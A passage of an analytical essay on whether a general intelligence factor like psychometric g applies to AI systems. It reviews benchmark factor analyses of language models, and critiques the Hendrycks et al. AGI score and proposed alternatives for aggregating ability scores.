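The pattern also doesn't measure how able the group is. Suppose a hundred chatbots each answer between 1% and 5% of the questions correctly on several hard tests, and the same chatbots come top every time. The first component might account for 90% of the variance, though none of the chatbots can do much. Adding 90 percentage points to every score would make them almost perfect but leave the correlations, and so the 90%, unchanged. A strong g factor is therefore not a threshold that a machine or a group of machines could pass on the way to AGI. Psychologists find g among people of both low and high ability, and report it in dogs and orangutans too.

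An individual's g score is their position on the first component relative to the rest of the group, so it depends on who else is in the group.

Researchers can look for something like g within a single person by testing them repeatedly. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe a study in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when someone's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too, though the relation was weaker than it is between people. Researchers could similarly run a model many times under varying conditions to learn whether its abilities vary together, but this wouldn't tell them how good those abilities are.

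### Rival explanations of the positive manifold

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every task draws on. Later psychologists suggested that people differ in how fast they process information or how efficiently their neurons work. On these accounts, g is a real property of a person, and it causes the correlations.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations can arise without such a cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, half of each test's total, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Three such tests produce the table above, with its first eigenvalue of 2, although nothing in the mind corresponds to the component.

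Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by development. It holds that abilities start out independent in a young child and then help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reading easier and reading teaches new words. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. It holds that tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, and that a few of these, such as control of attention, are used in nearly all tests and so limit performance on many of them.

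In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) calls the statistical summary "psychometric g" and the supposed cause "psychological g". Thomson and the later critics can accept psychometric g while denying psychological g, just as one can calculate a share index without thinking that it moves share prices. According to Gignac and Szodorai, even Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, thought it was a mistake to call g a psychological process, because a process can be studied in one person and g can't. But he did think that some general property of the nervous system must produce the correlations.

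### The dispute over g in psychology

The main reason to take g seriously is that it predicts success at school and work, and even health, better than most other psychological measures do. Different batteries of tests also give nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95. This counts against the objection that g is an accident of which tests psychologists chose. It doesn't count against Thomson's theory, which also implies that any two large and varied batteries will agree.

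Other objections concern what g leaves out. Louis Thurstone and Howard Gardner thought that it hides more informative differences. For example, a gifted writer who gets lost easily could have the same overall score as a gifted navigator who writes poorly. Robert Sternberg argued that the usual tests favour analytical reasoning over creative and practical ability. John Horn preferred a set of broad, correlated abilities with no general factor above them. Some psychologists who use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a hierarchy of human abilities with g at the top, tell colleagues that they may ignore g.

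Correlations alone can't settle the dispute, because different causes can produce the same correlations. Experiments on AI systems might help. Gignac and Szodorai suggest varying the systems' processing speed to see whether the correlations between their abilities change, an experiment nobody could do on people.

### A psychometric definition of AGI

In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence, and each gave a different definition. Gignac and Szodorai propose one for both psychology and computer science. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system using computational algorithms. Their operational definition replaces the goal with a novel standardised task whose answers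 can be marked objectively.

This definition doesn't set a threshold based on human performance. It requires novelty, which Gignac and Szodorai say Legg and Hutter's definition lacks. It also covers more than learning, which they consider only one of many abilities and too narrow a basis for Chollet's definition. They define artificial general intelligence separately, as the counterpart of human g, meaning the variance shared by AI systems' scores across a diverse range of tasks, including verbal and spatial ones.

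They therefore reject the common definition of AGI as human-level AI, because general intelligence in people exists at every level of ability. This makes their usage consistent with psychology. But under their definition, the hundred very weak chatbots described above would show AGI if their tests were varied enough, and AGI would disappear if only one AI system remained, however capable it was. The definition therefore doesn't answer the question companies and governments are asking, which is whether a new model can do most of what people do.

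Their distinction between intelligence and achievement is more useful. Achievement is what someone has attained in a field through instruction or practice, and expertise is an exceptionally high degree of it. The typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. In one study, two students reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. But such training hardly carries over to other tasks, and in later research practice with digits did not even improve memory for letters. We can therefore infer little about someone's general memory from a span of 106 digits reached through practice.

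The same applies to intelligence tests. People's scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of 36 visual puzzles, rise by about two points on the second attempt and about two more on the third, but the gain seems to come from familiarity with the format, not from better reasoning. Publishers therefore restrict access to many intelligence tests. AI developers, by contrast, have often trained systems on matrix puzzles and then tested them on the same kind of puzzle. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that most AI systems had shown artificial achievement, and perhaps expertise, but that evidence of artificial intelligence was weak.

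That verdict is dated, because GPT-6 Astra's results on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are much better evidence of success with novel tasks than anything available in 2024. The distinction still matters, but it is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the internet. Examiners can ask a person whether they have seen a puzzle before, whereas even a model's developer may not know how closely the training data resembled it.

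### Ilić and Gignac: 591 language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports the kind of study this definition requires. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Nine of their 12 tests consisted of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The other three used school mathematics problems, sentences with a gap to fill, and descriptions of everyday scenes for which the model had to choose the most likely continuation.

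Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four broad abilities from the CHC model beneath it, but that model failed because it produced impossible negative variances for two of the abilities. They replaced it with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of similar tests to be more closely related than the factors implied. In the revised model, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the total variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Because they revised the model to fit the same data, its exact structure needs to be confirmed on other language models, but the high correlations don't depend on that structure.

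The general factor may be stronger in machines than in people partly because the machines' tests were longer. Machines don't tire, and half of the tests had more than 500 questions, which reduces random error. But the average correlation among the six shortest tests was still 0.63. The narrow range of tests probably explains more of the difference. None of them covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and three of the mathematics tests drew on the same set of elementary questions. Testing people with only written exams would also give higher correlations than usual.

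Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". They had no spatial tests, and the models' scores might have reflected what they had learned in training. Krakauer reports that they decided the factor was achievement, but they left open whether it was achievement or intelligence. The correlations couldn't have settled this, because a student who studies hard for every subject and one who reasons well about every subject both get uniformly good marks.

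Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor (the correlation with parameter count was 0.54). Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

### Size, release date and near-copies

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from one benchmark and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor. After he removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built a statistical model that explicitly treated size as a cause of ability. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and he concluded that the single general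 factor was illusory.

His results support a weaker conclusion. An average correlation of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people, so much of the positive manifold remains after the correction. The model with size as a cause also differed from the original because Kearns had transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for flattening near the maximum. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the factors took 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. And if size does raise performance on every task, it is the kind of common cause Spearman was looking for, though engineers can look it up directly.

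A model's release date has a similar effect. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older. A model from 2019 will likewise do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations even if the abilities tested are unrelated. The research group Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, but warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to agree more.

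Many published models are also closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography* that a leaderboard with thousands of entries consists largely of modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting each version as an independent case makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards whichever base model has the most versions. They compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, with an average error of 0.21. Separate factors alone did nearly as well (0.22), but fitted the correlations between benchmarks less well.

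### Krakauer's rise and fall of G

Krakauer examined whether the general factor in AI, which he writes as G, has changed over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. He reports that only 42% of the possible scores were available, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on the new ones. Nineteen models had scores on all five central benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. Removing a linear time trend from each benchmark reduced that share to 77%.

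He also divided the models by period and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks, without the science test:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that G rose while all the companies took the same approach of training larger models on more text, and fell once they began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, programming and tool use. He concludes that AI capability is diversifying and moving away from general intelligence as psychologists define it.

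The samples are too small to support much of this. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the 64% figure can't be tested statistically. He checked the other periods with parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it is larger than those that shuffled data usually produce. Exactly one component passed in each period. He presents most of his results as descriptive, to be checked when more data exist.

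A larger sample might not support the conclusion either, because benchmarks become saturated. Suppose that four tests measure the same ability, and that each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. When the models' true ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, the tests correlate at 100/109, or about 0.92, and the first component explains 94% of the variance. If the models later bunch near the maximum, and the standard deviation of their true ability shrinks to 3 points, the correlation falls to 9/18, or 0.5, and the first component's share falls to 63%. These invented figures come close to the fall from 92% to 64% that Krakauer reports, although no new kind of ability has appeared. Krakauer discusses saturation but attributes the fall to specialisation.

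He also finds signs of specialisation beneath G. After removing the first component, he correlated what was left of the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the calculation would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. With five similar tests and no trade-offs, the average correlation would be −0.25. The two clearly positive correlations are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming. They may reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution,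 though the evidence comes from 19 models.

Shared training data make the remaining correlation harder to interpret. Companies train their models on much the same text from the internet, so two models may do well on two benchmarks because both were trained on more of that text, rather than because they share a mechanism for solving problems. Krakauer raises this possibility himself. Removing the time trend doesn't rule it out, because models released in the same month can differ in how much of the text they were trained on.

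Even if the fall in G is real, it doesn't show that machines are becoming less general in the everyday sense. If five companies each built a machine that could do everything a person can, the remaining differences between the machines might be small and unrelated, in which case G would almost vanish.

### Newer analyses

A larger and more recent sample gives little support for a second dimension. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard on which one organisation had tested every model in the same way. Ninety-six entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks, though some were the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and only one component passed the parallel analysis. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, or 59.6% after adjusting for release date. That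 drop is uncertain, because the data are compatible with both no drop and one of more than 30 percentage points.

Four of Zhu's benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work, so the study is also relevant to OpenAI's definition. These four did not form a separate factor. A simple average of the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in a withheld work benchmark. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. On this evidence, the ability to do office tasks, as these benchmarks measure it, is mostly the same as the ability to do well on other AI tests. However, the 11 predictors included the other three work benchmarks, which makes the prediction easier.

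*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so the field needs tests of more distinct and basic abilities. By contrast, Gignac and Szodorai report that a 2023 analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, of 29 models on 27 tasks, found three moderately correlated factors, for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The number of factors depends on which tests and models are included, as it does in psychology.

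Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* comes closest to the old argument over what g is. The first component explains only about half of the variance in its data. A second component, barely larger than chance would produce, separates models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that ranked highest on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

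The article describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one separately. The deep world resembles Spearman's view, while the contingent world has no close counterpart among theories of human intelligence, because people aren't designed to meet customer demand. The article treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become outstanding at mathematics as a result.

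The difference matters for anyone who judges generality by a list of tests. People who do well on the bar exam, Mitchell's example, tend to have many other abilities. Inferring the same about a machine requires a positive manifold among machines, meaning that their abilities correlate positively across tasks, including tasks outside the benchmarks. In a deep world the correlations would extend to those tasks, but in a contingent world they would cover only the tasks developers had spent money on.

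Epoch AI proposes testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on correlate with scores on other benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 was roughly such a benchmark in 2026. The smaller models failed it after scoring well on the earlier ARC tests, as one would expect if benchmark scores correlate because developers train models for each kind of task. GPT-6 Astra's success could reflect either this kind of training or an improvement in one general ability.

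## The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities

Factor analysis of people's test scores yields a g factor and also sorts the tests into groups, which psychologists have used to draw up a detailed list of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns such a list into a test for AI systems. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and scores each system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher; Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list.

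### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that people learn. His student John Horn added other abilities, such as visual and auditory processing. John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 sets of test scores and in 1993 arranged the results in three levels. The top level is g, the middle level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed, and the bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words in any order.

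Psychologists group abilities by how strongly test scores correlate. Suppose tests of vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, as do two tests of picturing shapes from different angles, but a verbal and a visual test correlate at only 0.4. Psychologists would then place separate verbal and visual abilities beneath g. Research on ageing also supports separating abilities. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) write in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that processing speed peaks at 18 or 19, working memory between 25 and 29, and crystallised knowledge between 60 and 70. If these were all one ability, they would probably rise and fall together.

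Defining AGI with a list of abilities that psychologists drew up for other purposes has the advantage, as Aguilera Briones points out, that nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing that a machine lacks it. This advantage doesn't extend to the tests and scoring, because Hendrycks and colleagues had machines in mind when they chose how to adapt the tests, where to set the pass marks and how much each ability should count.

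### From the theory to a score

Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities at 10% each. These abilities only loosely match those in CHC theory. "General knowledge" merges two of the theory's broad abilities, and "speed" merges up to three. They leave out touch and movement because they want to measure mental rather than physical abilities. Google DeepMind has since proposed its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

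Each ability divides into smaller parts with their own pass marks. Induction, for example, is worth four points, two for puzzles like Raven's matrices shown as pictures and two for the same kind of puzzle described in words. In each format, a system earns one point if it reaches the 50th percentile of people and two if it reaches the 90th. To test long-term memory storage, examiners disable external tools, open a new session and ask about something the system encountered 48 hours or a week earlier, with other experiences in between.

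The table gives an example of the kind of task used to test each ability, and the published scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10% each) | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
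| Mathematics | Work out the chance that an overbooked flight runs out of seats | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the figure that completes a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Hear two short tunes and say whether they are the same | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number first seen two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4% | 4% |
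| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a blue flash appears | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's scores are uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. Its 4% for retrieval comes entirely from fluency, such as listing ideas quickly, because it fails the test for made-up answers. To pass, it would need an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of them. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote the paper that introduced the AGI score.) In the speed tests, GPT-5 is faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic but too slow on the other seven.

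Hendrycks and colleagues have not published scores for the models of 2026. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in September Jolakoski and colleagues still used GPT-5's profile to represent leading AI systems. The 57% is therefore more than a year out of date. Later models would almost certainly do better, at least on reasoning. GPT-5 lost a point there for failing to notice when an unstated sorting rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that task to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

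Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave examiners free to use the best tests available at the time. This makes their definition harder to saturate or train for than a fixed benchmark, but two careful examiners can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to judge whether an examiner's decisions are reasonable.

### How many adults would score 100%

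The definition refers to a well-educated adult, but few such adults would get full marks. A perfect score requires ranking in the top 10% of people on the matrix puzzles. It also requires geometry at the level of school competitions, calculus with several variables, and the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit, in at least two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history. In one example memory test, the candidate sees 10 to 20 words and must recall at least 90% of them two days later.

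Even the easier pass marks exclude most people when a candidate has to meet all of them. Each of the ten speed tests requires only the average speed of a well-educated adult, which about half of such adults reach. If the ten speeds were unrelated, only one such adult in 1,024 would pass every test. The speeds are related, so more would pass. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the chance of being above average on all n tests is 1/(n + 1), or about 9% for ten tests. The six fluency tests set a similar standard, and adding them lowers the chance to 1/17, or about 6%, before counting any of the exams.

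The requirements for full marks in visual processing may exclude everybody, because they include producing a short realistic video, for instance of a bear catching a fish. People can't do this without a camera or software. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference between people and AI, and keep the task as a measure of imagination. The standard for SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, is lower. Its pass mark is 80%, while Khoja and Hiscott give a human average of 88.9% on part of the test.

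Hendrycks and colleagues reply that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, not for anyone with a college degree. They also write that they test abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. Both statements can be true of each ability on its own, but few people have all of the abilities at once, and the informal definition doesn't mention such people. If a machine is an AGI when it matches a well-educated adult, the threshold should be the total score that well-educated adults actually get. The paper reports no human total, but researchers could find it by giving the whole battery to a few hundred graduates.

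### An average in place of g

The AGI score uses an average in place of CHC theory's g. For people, this would be a small change, since ordinary intelligence tests also add up scores on different parts. Those parts correlate, so someone with a high total seldom does very badly on any of them, and an employer or school can learn most of what it wants to know from the total.

An average of ten machine abilities doesn't have that justification. GPT-5 combines perfect mathematics with no ability to store memories, which people hardly ever do, so a reader can't infer its separate abilities from the total. Fluid reasoning strongly predicts people's results on other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues give it no extra weight because the same may not be true of AI systems. They describe the equal weights as agnostic about which abilities matter most.

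That is a sensible reason for not copying the human weights, but it also removes the reason for having a total. Some CHC psychologists think g is real and important, so they can defend a total as an estimate of it. Others follow Horn in ignoring g and would report only a set of broad abilities. The AGI score follows neither group, since it has a total but no general factor for the total to estimate.

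The score also depends heavily on the choice of weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40%, it would rise to 74%. No choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead, however, because GPT-5 equals or beats it on every ability.

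### Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

Psychologists who compare groups of people by a test first check for measurement invariance. This means that the test relates to the ability in the same way in each group, so that people of equal ability get equal scores on average, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model,

expected score = a + b × ability

and invariance requires a and b to be the same for both groups. Consider an arithmetic test with long word problems in English. For native speakers a might be 40, and for people who have just started to learn the language it might be 20, with b = 5 for everyone. A native speaker and a learner who both have an ability of 10 will then score 90 and 70. The gap of 20 points reflects their English and not their arithmetic.

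The same problem can easily arise between people and machines. As part of a test of recognising letters, Hendrycks and colleagues ask how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". A child who gets this wrong probably can't read well. GPT-4 could summarise a novel but got no points for such questions, because a language model receives text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. Its score on the question therefore reflects the format of its input rather than how well it reads.

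Matrix puzzles provide more systematic evidence. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text rather than as the original images. They also mention an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. People would hardly notice the change. If the size of a picture affects the score that much, the puzzles were testing how well models perceive images as well as how well they reason. Hendrycks and colleagues give half the points for a verbal version, which only partly corrects for this.

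Researchers would need scores from many models on the whole battery to check invariance properly, but only two profiles exist. The closest available evidence is Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 language models, in which a structure with four CHC abilities beneath a general factor did not fit the data. Their tests covered too few kinds of task to settle the question, but machine abilities may well not divide into the same categories as human ones.

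Invariance matters less if the score only records which tasks a machine can do. If a model transcribes speech as accurately as a person does, then it can transcribe speech, whatever goes on inside it. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes take this modest view, as when they treat matrix puzzles as a direct measure of one kind of reasoning and not as a sign of overall intelligence. But they also say they want to find out whether AI systems have the underlying abilities that people have. This second aim depends on invariance, which they haven't shown to hold.

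### Combining ten scores into one

The aggregation rule makes no difference at 100%, because a system can reach that total only with full marks on all ten abilities. In this respect the definition works like the Metaculus list, which requires a system to pass every test. The rule matters below 100%, where all the published scores lie, and it would also matter if someone lowered the threshold so that more adults could reach it. A model could exceed Khoja's 95%, for example, with only 6 of the 10 points for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a system that scores 90% with nothing for storage and therefore has a kind of amnesia.

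Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He replaces it with a family of averages called power means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how far a high score can offset a low one. For a system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the results are:

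| p | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic mean | 50% |
| 0 | geometric mean | 30% |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 18% |
| towards −∞ | lowest score | 10% |

The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, M(p) approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Fourati prefers to average M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total, because his inputs differ slightly from the published profile.

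The zero for memory storage causes trouble here. A product that includes a zero is zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is exactly 0% however good its other nine scores are. Fourati nevertheless reports 16%, although his text describes the same result as near zero. The 16% comes from a technical precaution. To keep the calculation from breaking down, he replaces any zero with a floor of one in a million. The other nine scores multiply to about 0.009, so the geometric mean becomes

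(0.009 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.16

With a floor of 1%, which is still a very poor memory, it would be

(0.009 × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 0.39

| Value used for the zero | Geometric mean | Average over p from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22% |
| one in a million | 16% | 24% |
| 1% | 39% | 36% |

No test of memory could distinguish an ability of one in a million from none, yet using that floor instead of zero raises the geometric mean by 16 points. The result also depends on the units. Fourati defines the scores as running from 0 to 100, and on that scale the same floor would give a geometric mean of about 10%. His averaged measure is steadier when the floor is tiny, but it rises by half when the floor goes up to 1%.

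A good argument for penalising gaps is that abilities depend on one another. An assistant that forgets every conversation can't be trusted with a month-long project, however well it reasons. Khoja and Hiscott likewise write that a system is arguably only as capable as its weakest link. Taken literally, this would mean using the lowest score as the overall score, which would be 0% for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the subtitle of their article puts AI about halfway to AGI, which is true only of the arithmetic mean.

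But strict averages have consequences that few people would accept. A person born deaf would score nothing on most of the auditory tests, and a zero for that ability would make their geometric mean zero. Henry Molaison, an American who lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, scored 112 on an intelligence test two years later. His memory loss was severe enough that he needed care for the rest of his life, but psychologists did not conclude that he had no general intelligence.

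Strict averages also give the most influence to whichever test is hardest. Fourati also applies his method to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks, on which GPT-5.1 scored 94% in one mathematics competition and 1% on MathArena Apex, a collection of much harder contest problems. The 1% lowers its overall result just as a missing memory would, though almost every human would also fail those problems. The method can therefore expose a serious weakness only if every test covers something essential and is of reasonable difficulty.

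Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives GPT-5 than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. Less than a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that result alone does not show whether its memory had improved.

### Ranking models by many tests

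One could avoid the problem of scales by using only the order in which models rank on each test. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, shows that this approach has limits. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining several voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking can meet three modest conditions for every possible set of votes. The conditions are that the group prefers A to B if all voters do, that no single voter decides everything, and that the group's order of A and B depends only on how voters order those two.

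Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI, with tests as voters and models as candidates. Here is a small example in which models are ranked by their average place. On three of five tests A beats B, and on the other two B beats A:

A: (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 5 = 1.4

B: (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 1.6

A leads. Then a third model, C, enters. It comes last on the first three tests and between B and A on the other two:

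A: (3 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 1.8

B: (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 1.6

Now B leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C beats neither of them overall.

The AGI score averages scores rather than ranks, so a new model can't change the score of an old one, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But averaging assumes that a point for mathematics is worth the same as a point for memory. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. In both kinds, the more the models' rankings differed from test to test, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered. Any test of general intelligence therefore faces a conflict, because it needs varied tests to cover a wide range of abilities, but that variety makes the combined result less stable.

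### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which an AI system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. In one of their two examples, developers make up for a language model's lack of long-term storage by putting past conversations and whole programs into its working memory, which can hold very long texts. In the other, developers let models search the internet or a database before answering because models recall facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, which is why examiners have to switch off external tools for the memory tests.

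The case against long texts as a substitute for memory is fairly strong. A person talking nonstop produces about 9,000 words an hour, or roughly 12,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes. A model that can hold a million tokens would run out of room after some 83 hours of speech, or about ten working days. An employee who forgot everything older than that, or who had to reread it all before each reply, would be at a real disadvantage.

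But people often use workarounds without anyone thinking them less intelligent. Blind people read braille by touch, and doctors look up doses. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further than this point requires when they argued in 1998 that if a man with Alzheimer's disease always carries a notebook and relies on it as others rely on memory, the notebook is part of his memory.

It is also hard to tell which of a machine's methods are workarounds. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, using their skill with text to make up for weak reasoning in a single pass. That fits the description of a contortion, yet GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that allowed it. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings, but would object to one that stores documents and looks them up. In 2025 ChatGPT could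 already save some facts and preferences from one conversation to the next, so it might have passed a test in which a user asks for a certain punctuation style and checks a week later. GPT-5 scored zero for storage, presumably because it was graded without that feature, so the result depends, as with ARC-AGI-3, on what the examiner counts as the system.

It would be better to judge a workaround by where it fails. If a notebook, a database or a long text lets a system recall what it needs for as long as a person could, at an acceptable cost and without reminders, then the system has the ability for all practical purposes. If the workaround breaks down after ten days, a month-long test will reveal this, so the examiner need not ban it in advance. Most of the paper's objections are to failures of this kind, since they concern cost, overload and tasks that last for weeks. Disabling tools makes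 sense for finding out what the model can do by itself. Developers want to know this, but the definition requires only that a system match an adult, who can use a notebook.

### Objections to the theory and the authors' replies

CHC theory has critics within psychology, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two critical papers from 2019 without answering them. In one, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argue that g accounts for most of the reliable differences between people on commercial intelligence tests, and that the broad abilities add too little to justify the detailed profiles many school psychologists draw up. If they are right, a profile of ten abilities describes a person poorly. The objection has less force for machines, because a machine can be very strong in one ability and very weak in another. But then the case for the ten abilities can't rest on how well the theory fits people.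 The ten abilities are a useful checklist of things that minds do, and a different checklist might be as useful.

Another difficulty is that three of the ten abilities (knowledge, literacy and mathematics) consist largely of what schools teach. Gignac and Szodorai would classify success in these areas as achievement rather than intelligence. GPT-5's total of 57 points consists of 29 out of 30 on these three abilities and 28 out of 70, or 40%, on the other seven.

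Aguilera Briones argues that the definition leaves open whether performing well on assigned tasks is enough. A well-educated adult also finds things to do without being prompted. The ten abilities include making a plan when asked, but not deciding when one is needed. Aguilera Briones adds that the score measures coverage of many areas without requiring a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions.

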